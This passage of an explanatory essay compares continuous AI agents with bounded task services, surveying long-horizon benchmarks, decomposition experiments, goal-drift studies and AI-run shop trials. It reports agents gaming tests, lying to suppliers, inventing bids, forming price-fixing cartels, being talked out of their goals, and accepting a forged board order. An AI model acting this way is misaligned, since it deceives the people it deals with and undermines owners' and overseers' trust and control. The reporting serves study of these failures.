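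A unified agent and bounded services could still differ in how often each attempt succeeds. A unified agent remembers why its last attempt failed, so its next attempt might succeed more than 64% of the time. But it might also repeat a misunderstanding that a service starting fresh would not have. In either arrangement, repeating work and comparing the results can help. Researchers have used votes among repeated attempts to complete more than a million steps of a puzzle without an error.

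A unified agent that wanted the project to continue regardless of the test results would have a reason to get bad work past the checker. But a bounded service could have a similar reason within a single task if its training had rewarded it for passing tests. The cheating that METR found was in bounded tasks like this.

### Why longer horizons don't settle the dispute

A longer horizon makes bounded services more useful. With an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, a 2,000-hour project must be split into about 645 pieces for each to succeed 80% of the time. If the horizon grew tenfold, the project would need about 65. People would have fewer tasks to specify, and there would be fewer hand-offs at which information in the project record could be lost. A bank could ask a service to move one whole payment system and return it with passing tests, without first listing every function that needed changing.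 Drexler could reasonably count this in favour of his model.

The same growth makes a unified agent more feasible. An orchestrator that can handle 160 hours of connected work is closer to supervising a project alone than one that can handle 16. Fewer hand-offs also give people fewer chances to review the work before it continues. A manager who used to approve something every few hours might now see the work once a fortnight. Ngo expects competition to push in this direction.

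METR's time-horizon measurement can't distinguish a bounded service from a unified agent, because every run ends with its task. Even a system with a 2,000-hour horizon, which could complete a year's work in one run, might be a bounded service or might carry its aim into the next project.

The measurement also reflects both the model and its harness. METR chooses a harness for each model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks before the main test. When METR moved its tests to different software, most estimates changed only a little, but the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes on the same tasks. Some of the growth in the horizon could therefore come from better tools or note-keeping during a run, rather than from the model's own ability to keep track of the work.

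### Work without a history

The tasks in the suite are self-contained and have clear instructions. METR says agents are better compared with a new hire or freelance contractor than with someone who already knows the project. This design makes the test fair to people and machines, but it removes much of what makes a long project difficult. The aim stays the same throughout, and nobody has to take over a former colleague's half-finished work. Lee points out that in real workplaces it may not be clear what needs doing, and goals may change as people work.

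METR has openly listed differences between its original tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes in the critical essay *Against the METR graph*. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for judgement. None of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake severely. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many workers.

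That goes too far, since the scores show that agents can now finish connected pieces of technical work that they couldn't attempt two years ago. But the scores overstate what agents can do in messier conditions. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October.

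METR has begun to test other kinds of work. In September, it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a set of conceptual arguments and a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget (METR, 2026). A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covered more open-ended work and much longer tasks.

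Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. They rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Designing an evaluation takes more judgement than fixing a program, but a model can do it without having to work from someone else's notes or adapt to a change of aim partway through.

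## Experiments that compare divided and continuous work

METR's time horizons describe single runs, so they can't show whether a continuous agent would do better than a series of fresh episodes on the same job. So far, researchers have tested parts of that comparison on short tasks, mostly with models from 2024 and 2025.

### Ten minutes per programmer

In the oldest of these experiments, the research organisation Ought used people to study factored cognition, the idea that people can solve a complex problem by splitting it into pieces, each of which someone can work on without knowing about the rest. In principle, someone could help with a hard physics problem without knowing it involved physics. If this worked for people who had ten minutes each, developers might be able to combine AI systems trained to imitate ten minutes of human work.

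Goldhaber and Evans describe a simple version in *solving math problems by relay*. From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematical insight and working code. One of the easier problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player read the problem, made notes in a shared document and started a program. Every ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and code, until someone computed the right answer.

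The players started 40 problems and solved four in a total of 48 hours of work. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay's average of 72 minutes per problem falls within that range, but the players were spread unevenly. Fifteen of the 40 chains had five people or fewer, so those problems got 50 minutes at most. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is "probably" less efficient for inexperienced players, because nobody ran a rigorous comparison with people working alone.

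The longest chain had 41 players and failed because of a mistake in one line of code. No player could both understand the program and find the mistake in ten minutes. One participant recalled that some documents ran to ten pages, listed everything people had tried without giving a clear next step, and took the whole turn to read. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a small, separate job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players also began to mark which notes their successors could skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document.

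An AI episode can read ten pages in seconds, so much of the time pressure would disappear. The bug that survived is more relevant to AI. Each new player came to the task fresh but inherited the same faulty program, and most had little choice but to trust it.

In another of Ought's experiments, people judged arguments about film reviews, and each participant saw one step of an argument without the review or the other steps. Participants could identify some bad arguments by their implausible steps, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even though the arguments had no more than five steps. A checker who sees only one piece of a project might have the same difficulty, because a step can look reasonable until someone compares it with the evidence it came from.

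### A million moves without an error

Dividing work into tiny pieces has worked much better in at least one case with AI. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. When other researchers asked leading models to write out a whole solution in one go, the models usually managed five or six disks (31 or 63 moves). With more disks, their success rate fell to zero.

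The new system, called MAKER, never asks a model for more than one move. It works like this:

1. A program makes a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt contains the overall strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model replies with the next move and the positions that result from it.
3. The program throws away any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, because both are signs that the model has become confused.
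4. The program puts the same question to the model repeatedly, in separate calls, until one answer has three more votes than any other.
5. It passes the winning positions to the next step.

Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers contain the same mistake, which is the worst case for voting. The first answer to lead by *k* votes is then right with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). Raising this probability to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect solution.

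| Chance that one answer is wrong | Lead of 2 votes | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | Almost 0 | 34% | 98.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 98% |

Without voting, a model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves would have about a 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ chance of finishing. With voting, the lead a move needs to win grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long needs few extra votes per move. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error. It settled most moves within a few votes, though one took 18 rounds.

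Like the calculation with 250 eight-hour pieces, the formula assumes that mistakes are independent. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong twice. But in the full run, mistakes recurred on some moves more often than chance would predict, especially when the program accepted long replies or repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding those replies made repeated mistakes rarer.

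The puzzle is an unusually favourable case for divided work. Every prompt contained a strategy that works, so no model had to find a plan or notice that one was failing. A short list of disk positions describes the whole state of the puzzle, whereas the documents for Naur's compiler didn't give its new programmers everything they needed. The strategy also allows only one correct move at each point, so the program can count votes by looking for exact matches. Two good plans for a drug trial would almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which they mostly did not. They leave open which important tasks are hard to divide this way, and Ngo doubts Drexler on that point.

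The result still shows that a task with a million dependent steps can be completed without any model keeping track of the goal for more than one step, which rules out one simple argument for unified agents. Each call's prompt restated the goal, and an ordinary program kept the process going.

### When a model reads its own mistakes

A continuing agent carries its past work with it, which can make its later work worse. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured this effect with a deliberately easy task. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They supplied both the plan and the knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the work.

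Most of the models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. But even the best of the first group, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by the fifteenth turn. The models could reliably look up numbers or add pairs of numbers when they did either job alone, but they made mistakes when they had to do both while keeping track of the total. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the task needed no extra knowledge.

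If each turn carried the same small risk of error, accuracy on a single turn would stay level. Instead it fell as the conversation grew. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They found two separate effects:

- With a perfectly correct history, many models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, because the context was longer. The largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, had almost overcome this problem.
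- With more errors in the history, accuracy fell further, and making the models larger didn't fix this. The researchers call the effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict what comes next will tend to continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

A fresh episode removes the old answers from the model's context, so they no longer make new errors more likely. But it can't correct an error already in the project record. If the total is 12 too high at turn 40, a fresh episode can add the next number correctly, but its total will still be 12 too high. The same thing happened to the 41 programmers, who each started fresh with the same bug.

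Sinha and colleagues tried something close to fresh episodes by keeping only the most recent turns in the context of a 12-billion-parameter model. The model kept going for longer with fewer turns in its context. This works because the task needs only the last total. Cutting a drug programme's history in the same way might remove the reason for rejecting a compound along with the failed attempts. Sinha and colleagues also asked models to recheck their earlier totals. This helped some models at first, but it filled their context sooner, and they then did worse.

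Voting, which made the Hanoi result possible, barely helped here, partly because it needs a model that is right more than half the time. When the researchers named two words in each turn, models that answered without writing out their reasoning nearly always failed. The small gain with one word per turn is harder to explain. Perhaps the votes were often wrong together because they were all based on the same conversation, including its earlier errors.

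The case for fresh episodes is weaker with models that reason at length before answering. Qwen3 models in this mode were no less accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. In their written reasoning, they worked through each new turn without referring to earlier answers, so they got part of the benefit of a fresh start within a continuous run. Such models could also do much more in one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

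It isn't clear how much of this applies to real work. The researchers read notes on failed runs from three agent tests that were more realistic, and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, depending on the test. They warn that whether a given step in these runs was wrong is a matter of judgement. An agent repairing software also needs to remember some of its mistakes, or it may try the same bad repair again.

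### One agent or several

The experiments so far each tested one arrangement. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared several on the same tasks, with the same prompts, tools and total allowance for reasoning. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. A single agent worked in one continuous loop with access to its full history, as far as its context allowed. The teams took four forms:

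- independent agents, whose answers a program simply joined together;
- an orchestrator that assigned work and checked the results;
- a debate in which all the agents could exchange messages;
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents.

The table gives average success rates and shows how the best and worst teams compared with one agent.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
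|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (orchestrator) | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (debate) | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (debate) | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2% | −15% |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39% | −70% |

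The gains in finance came from searching several sources at once. A single agent tended to pursue one line of research at a time and run out of turns before covering enough. In a team, one agent could read news and regulation, another company filings, and a third could study the company's operations, while the orchestrator combined their findings.

The Minecraft task had too little work to divide usefully. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent handled the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. The first two jobs needed almost no work, but the agents still used part of their allowance discussing them.

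Work can sometimes be divided even when each step depends on the last. Every move in the Towers of Hanoi depends on the one before it, and MAKER divided that puzzle completely. MAKER passed the full state of the puzzle from one episode to the next, whereas the Minecraft teams split a few closely connected steps among agents with different roles. MAKER also used at least three calls for every move, while Kim and colleagues held the budget constant. A long project would mostly need to be divided from one episode to the next, as in MAKER, so the Minecraft losses are weaker evidence against bounded services than they appear.

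Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents starts to hurt performance once a single agent can complete about 45% of the tasks. The office tasks are an exception, and the statistical support for the threshold weakened when the researchers corrected for testing many relationships on only six sets of tasks. If the pattern holds, better models will make teams unnecessary for more of today's work, but a single agent may at first complete less than 45% of harder tasks, so teams could still help there. That would fit Shah's prediction that integrated systems overtake structured ones later on harder tasks.

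These were all short jobs. The systems used an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial (a token is a word or part of a word), and a single agent took about seven turns. For software repair and command-line work, each combination covered only 20 tasks, so small differences there mean little. As in METR's tests, even the single agent stopped when its task ended, so the comparison measures the value of having all the information in one place, but not the value of a lasting goal.

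### How teams fail

Teams of AI agents often fail because the agents are badly briefed. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues, examined seven popular software frameworks for running such teams. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that the teams often did little better than single agents on more than 200 tasks. About 42% of the failures came from the specification or design of the system, for example when a role was unclear or an agent had no rule for when to stop. Another 37% came from misunderstandings between agents, including missing context and conflicting assumptions. The rest came from checking work badly or stopping too early.

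The collection has since grown to more than 1,600 annotated runs, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). The percentages describe why teams failed. A vague instruction can also make a single agent fail, but a team has more places where this can happen because each member needs instructions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that rewording the prompts wasn't enough to fix the problems, which needed deeper changes to how the agents worked together.

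Discussion between agents can create errors as well as remove them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 failed runs in which agents debated over several rounds, on subjects from medicine to finance. Many failures began after the agents first read each other's answers. Sometimes the group suppressed a minority's correct answer or kept a mistaken framing of the problem from round to round. The study covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often debate does more harm than good. It does suggest one advantage of MAKER's voters, which never saw each other's answers and so couldn't influence one another.

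Adding members to a team eventually does more harm than good, as Brooks found with programmers. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and concluded that beyond three or four agents a fixed budget left too little reasoning for each. A later study, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), found that teams building an application used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, and more in larger teams. The second figure is based on token use rather than the quality of the result, so the two aren't competing estimates of the best team size.

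### Keeping a goal under pressure

In a long project, an agent has to keep its goal as well as its knowledge. A continuing agent's behaviour might gradually depart from the goal it was given, which is called goal drift. In their *Technical Report* on the subject, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested for goal drift in a simulated investment fund called Apex Capital.

The researchers made a language model the fund's manager and gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each simulated quarter, the agent read news and emails and bought or sold shares. The researchers then added pressure towards a conflicting goal. For example, employees and investors complained that the fund should care more about profit, and news articles praised its more profitable rivals. None of these messages directly told the agent to change its goal.

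The drift score compares how the agent invested with and without the pressure. If it put 80% of its available money into suitable shares without the pressure and 60% with it, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and the highest possible score is 1. The researchers averaged the scores over 20 pairs of runs.

All four models drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make a profit. A stronger prompt, with instructions to treat the goal as the only one and ignore the other, reduced drift significantly in every case. With this prompt, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

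In a second test, the agent had to pursue profit first so that it could cut emissions later. For example, it might have to build the fund up to $5 billion and then switch to low-emission companies. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted from the original goal afterwards. The researchers linked this drift to a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the context, which could include, for example, eight quarters of buying oil shares.

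A fresh episode that read only the original goal and the current holdings would not have that record. It would still face the same pressure if the harness passed on all the complaints or an earlier episode had summarised them as a reason to change course. The project record would therefore need to separate the aim from people's comments on it, and a person with authority would have to approve any change to the aim.

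These agents had nearly the opposite fault from the one Soares worries about, since a few emails could move them off a target they were supposed to keep. How much of that movement was a fault is debatable, because a human fund manager who ignored every complaint from investors would soon lose the job. An agent on a long project has to resist distracting emails but still obey a real decision to change the aim, and the drift score measures only whether it resists distraction.

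All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may keep to their goals better. But *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on the same test, concludes that pressure in an agent's context can undermine its goal.

### Random failures and consistent ones

An agent that fails after a long run may have been pursuing the wrong goal, or its behavior may have become erratic. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these causes by running models on the same task many times. They attribute errors that are consistent across runs to bias and errors that differ between runs to variance. They define incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance.

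For a task with a numerical answer, the average squared error equals the bias squared plus the variance. Suppose the right answer is 100 and a model outputs 90 in half its runs and 130 in the other half. Its average answer is 110, so the squared bias is 10², or 100. Each answer is 20 away from that average, so the variance is 20², or 400. The average squared error is 500, and the incoherence is 400/500, or 80%.

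In one study, failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting, and this held for every task and leading model measured. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others, so the researchers doubt that size alone will remove the problem.

This is some evidence against an agent that consistently pursues an unintended goal, since consistent pursuit would show up as bias. But incoherence measures only the share of error that is random, so it could rise even as a model made far fewer mistakes overall. A rare failure with a consistent aim could also still do great harm.

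The result also matters for checking errors. Repeating a task and comparing the answers works well against random errors, because the wrong answers differ from one another, but it does nothing about a bias that every copy shares. If long runs fail mostly at random, developers have a reason to split them into shorter episodes and compare several attempts at each, at least where someone can tell whether two results agree.

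### The comparison still missing

None of these experiments compared a continuing agent with re-briefed episodes of the same model on a months-long project. The closest was Sinha and colleagues' test with a shortened history, but its task was adding numbers. The experiments also didn't change the requirements halfway through in a way that made finished work useless, as the wrong choice of protein would in the drug programme.

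A fairer test could use software projects that last several months. In one group, an agent would keep working and summarise its own history whenever its context filled up. In the other, a new episode would start each morning from the project record. Both groups would have the same model, tools and budget. In the second month, the client would drop one requirement and add another that conflicted with the original design. Judges who didn't know which arrangement had produced the software would then assess the results.

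If the continuing agent did better, that wouldn't show that it needed a lasting goal. When a model's weights stay fixed while it works, the two arrangements differ only in the text the model reads at each point. The continuing agent might do better because its own summaries contained more useful knowledge than the morning briefing. Researchers could check this by giving those summaries to the fresh episodes. They could study goals separately by changing the project's aim and measuring how quickly each group switched to the new one. A system that learned from its work by updating its weights would be a different case, because no briefing could pass on everything it had learned.

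Such a test would be expensive because it would need many long projects. If one arrangement completed 60% of its projects and the other 80%, each group would need about 80 projects, by a standard calculation, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At three months each, the 160 projects would take 40 years of running time in total, although they could run side by side.

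## Trials of AI agents running a business

Running an organisation is the hardest kind of long project for bounded services, because each service needs an end point and the organisation doesn't have one. A drug programme ends when a regulator approves or refuses the drug, but someone has to keep restocking a shop and reconsidering whether it should sell different things or close. Running an organisation is also the kind of project where developers have come closest to leaving one agent in charge for months.

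### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, began with a simulation. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, gave an agent $500 and a vending machine with 12 slots. A run goes like this:

1. The agent searches the web for popular products and emails wholesalers. Another model, GPT-4o, writes the wholesalers' replies.
2. The agent orders by email, and the goods arrive a few days later.
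3. A second agent, standing in for a human helper, stocks the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash on request.
4. Every morning the agent gets a list of what sold, along with any new email. A formula calculates sales from the prices, the choice of products, the season and the weather.
5. The agent pays a fee of $2 a day. The run ends if it can't pay for ten days in a row, or after 2,000 messages.

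A typical run uses about 25 million tokens, but the model is shown only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. It can keep older information in a scratchpad, a store of labelled facts or a searchable database. The score is the agent's final net worth, counting cash and unsold stock. Each model had five runs, and one person did the same job for five hours through a chat window.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped | Average day the 30,000 tokens filled up |
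|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | Never (67 days played) | Not applicable |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human on average. In its best run it tracked daily sales and worked out that weekends were busier, but in its worst run it sold nothing. The human result comes from one person with no experience of the task, so it is a rough guide at best. But that person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they played, whereas every model failed in some runs.

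### Why the agents failed

Most of the failures began when an agent tried to stock the machine too early. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent told its helper to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. The helper reported an error. A person would have tried again in the afternoon, but the agents often tried to solve a problem that didn't exist and rarely returned to running the business.

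In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and declared it closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of the account, the agent reported a cybercrime to the FBI. For about 1,300 messages, an o3-mini agent typed out the names of its tools instead of calling them.

Whenever an agent stopped using its tools in these runs, the harness sent it a message to continue its mission. Sonnet replied that there was no longer a business to run. The agent still had its aim but had lost track of the state of the business, and repeating the aim did not correct that.

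Backlund and Petersson checked whether a full context window caused the breakdowns. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.17 between the day the 30,000-token window filled up and the day sales stopped. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation is about 0.81. Even that wouldn't show that full windows caused the breakdowns, because an agent that uses few messages per simulated day will reach both events later in the calendar.

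Forgetting is an unlikely cause of the typical failure, which started from an email the agent had just received. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its context window filled, and Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini agents 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history, the agents with more history did worse. That test used one weak model and had very uneven results, so it doesn't establish that less memory is better.

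Notes didn't help much either. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day and never read it back.

### From $500 to $11,000

Andon Labs later made the simulation harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the year-end bank balance, averaged over five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, according to Futurism. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in July 2026.

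The record is about 18% of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, though no person has earned that much in the simulation. Newer models don't always score higher. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs calls Opus 4.8 a step back in performance but a step forward in alignment, because the company could find none of the deception it had seen in earlier models.

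The deception returned with later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that an agent built on Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with other agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

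Some of this comes from a separate contest, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents trade and compete at one location. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives different scores for Arena, with GPT-5.6 Sol first at about $7,400 and Opus 5 second at about $7,000.

In the worst runs of 2025, agents gave up on making money, while in the troubling runs of 2026 they kept pursuing profit but dropped the ordinary limits on how to earn it. An owner who wants both profit and honest dealing needs an agent that keeps pursuing both over time, but a score based on the bank balance measures only profit.

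### Simulated companies

TheAgentCompany, an earlier test, gives agents separate office jobs in a simulated software company. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent completed 30% of them. That figure predates the models in the 2026 simulations. It is also weak evidence of how well agents can run a company, since a bad decision in one job doesn't affect the next.

He and colleagues instead put an agent in charge of a start-up for a simulated year, with $200,000 and a fixed staff. The agent picks contracts and assigns employees to them. About a third of the contracts on offer come from clients who pay well but add so much work after signing that the deadline is nearly impossible to meet. The agent can identify these clients only by a history of failed contracts.

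The agent sees only its last 20 turns out of hundreds, but the harness inserts its scratchpad into every prompt. Its notes therefore stay in view, whereas Sonnet, running its vending machine, could write a note and never see it again. If the agent doesn't write down which clients to avoid, that information will soon be lost.

Three of the 12 models finished with more than $1 million on average, led by Claude Opus 4.6 with $1.27 million. Seven finished with less than they started with. Use of the scratchpad was the strongest predictor of success, yet about two-thirds of the runs never produced a list of clients to avoid. Scratchpad use may not have caused the success, since a model that writes good notes probably makes good decisions too. The trial still shows that a company can last a simulated year when the model running it remembers almost nothing except what is in a file.

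*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a company that is harder to run. The agent starts with $1 million and runs a software subscription business for 500 simulated days, using 34 tools and a large database. It has to infer customer satisfaction from cancellations, support requests and social media. Research spending takes days or weeks to pay off, and competitors and customers' tastes keep changing.

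Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended above $1 million in their best runs, and none of them made money in every run. Opus 4.8 tried many things early, built up cash and then became passive. It attracted more customers than Fable 5 but lost them all partway through. Fable 5 kept adjusting its strategy and retained a smaller number of customers.

A simple program that followed fixed rules beat every model. This is weaker evidence for procedures over judgement than it first appears, because people who write rules for a market they designed probably know things about it that the agents had to discover. The same rules might fail in a real company.

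In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six agents ran the farmers, roasters and retailers of a simulated coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra. *AutoVend* (2026) extends the vending business to several sites and lists five other shop simulations from the same year. It measures how well agents run each site, because it is hard to tell from a final balance why a business succeeded.

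### A shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic and Andon Labs also ran a trial with real customers, in which an agent nicknamed Claudius sold snacks and other goods to Anthropic's staff in San Francisco. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase of the trial.

In the first phase, in spring 2025, Claudius was a single agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the products, set the prices, decided when to restock and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs' employees filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. The shop's full history was too long for the model's context, so Anthropic gave the agent tools for recording information such as its balance and expected cash.

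The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes at a loss, and customers talked it into giving them discounts and free goods. After one customer pointed out that nearly everyone who could buy from the shop qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

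On 31 March, Claudius wrote about a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It then recovered, helped by a note about a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place, in which someone had explained its behaviour as an April Fool's joke. The false note happened to get the shop working again, but it was now in the project record, and a new episode would have had no reason to doubt it.

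For the second phase, Anthropic changed several things at once:

- The agents used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5.
- Claudius got a customer database, a web browser, reminders, a way to collect payment before ordering, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost.
- Anthropic's instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request.
- A second agent, Seymour Cash, became chief executive and set targets.
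- A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom clothing and gifts.

The business grew to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the required checks among the most useful changes. Prices went up and promised delivery times got longer, but both became realistic. Anthropic's staff compared the checks to institutional memory, since a checklist can stop an agent repeating a mistake it doesn't remember. They also thought Clothius helped by letting Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

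The chief executive agent was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credit, and on some nights it and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Both agents used the same model, so the chief executive shared many of Claudius's weaknesses.

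People did a lot to keep the shop on course. Claudius couldn't pay for anything without checking with a human. When both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, an employee told them that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. During a staff vote on a name for the chief executive agent, Claudius mistakenly announced that the staff had elected a colleague as chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. The instructions stated the aim throughout, but the agents often gave in when a customer argued against it. Simulated emails had the same effect on the agents managing funds in the goal-drift experiments.

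Reporters at the Wall Street Journal tried hard to exploit this weakness. Anthropic let them run a kiosk with a $1,000 balance. Futurism reports that the agent bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. According to a passage of the Journal's report quoted on Hacker News, someone produced an official-looking document in which the board suspended the powers of the chief executive, a second AI agent. The chief executive accepted it, and everything became free. The record contained a forged change of authority, and neither agent had a reliable way to check who had written it.

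### Shops with employees

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent named Luna. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a credit card and two employees to manage, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Rent alone would use up the $100,000 in about 13 months, so people had made the largest decision about the shop's costs before Luna made any.

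Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish account of a New York Times report, describes a trial in which Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran a shop. Luna found contractors, interviewed applicants and wrote a staff handbook. It also kept ordering candles, and it bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale in the shop. Scheduling mistakes closed the shop for several days, and memory lapses and inconsistent decisions caused day-to-day problems.

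Andon Market lost about $13,000 in its early weeks, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. That looks too low if it means sales, because rent is about $250 a day and one attendant working eight hours at $23 an hour costs another $184. That leaves about $66 to pay for the goods and everything else.

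KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the agent told the local television station it could make a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarised a newspaper's visit to the shop, which had no customers during the visit and was losing money fast.

An ordinary shop with these results might already have closed. Andon Market's agent is instructed to make a profit, but the founders have kept the shop open for a different reason. Observer reports that Backlund and Petersson are using it to learn what the agent can and can't handle, rather than to earn retail margins.

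Andon Labs is also the staff's legal employer, and its own people handle employment matters, such as arranging pay when Luna cancels a shift. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna decided in August to dismiss an employee. That decision therefore took effect through a company run by people.

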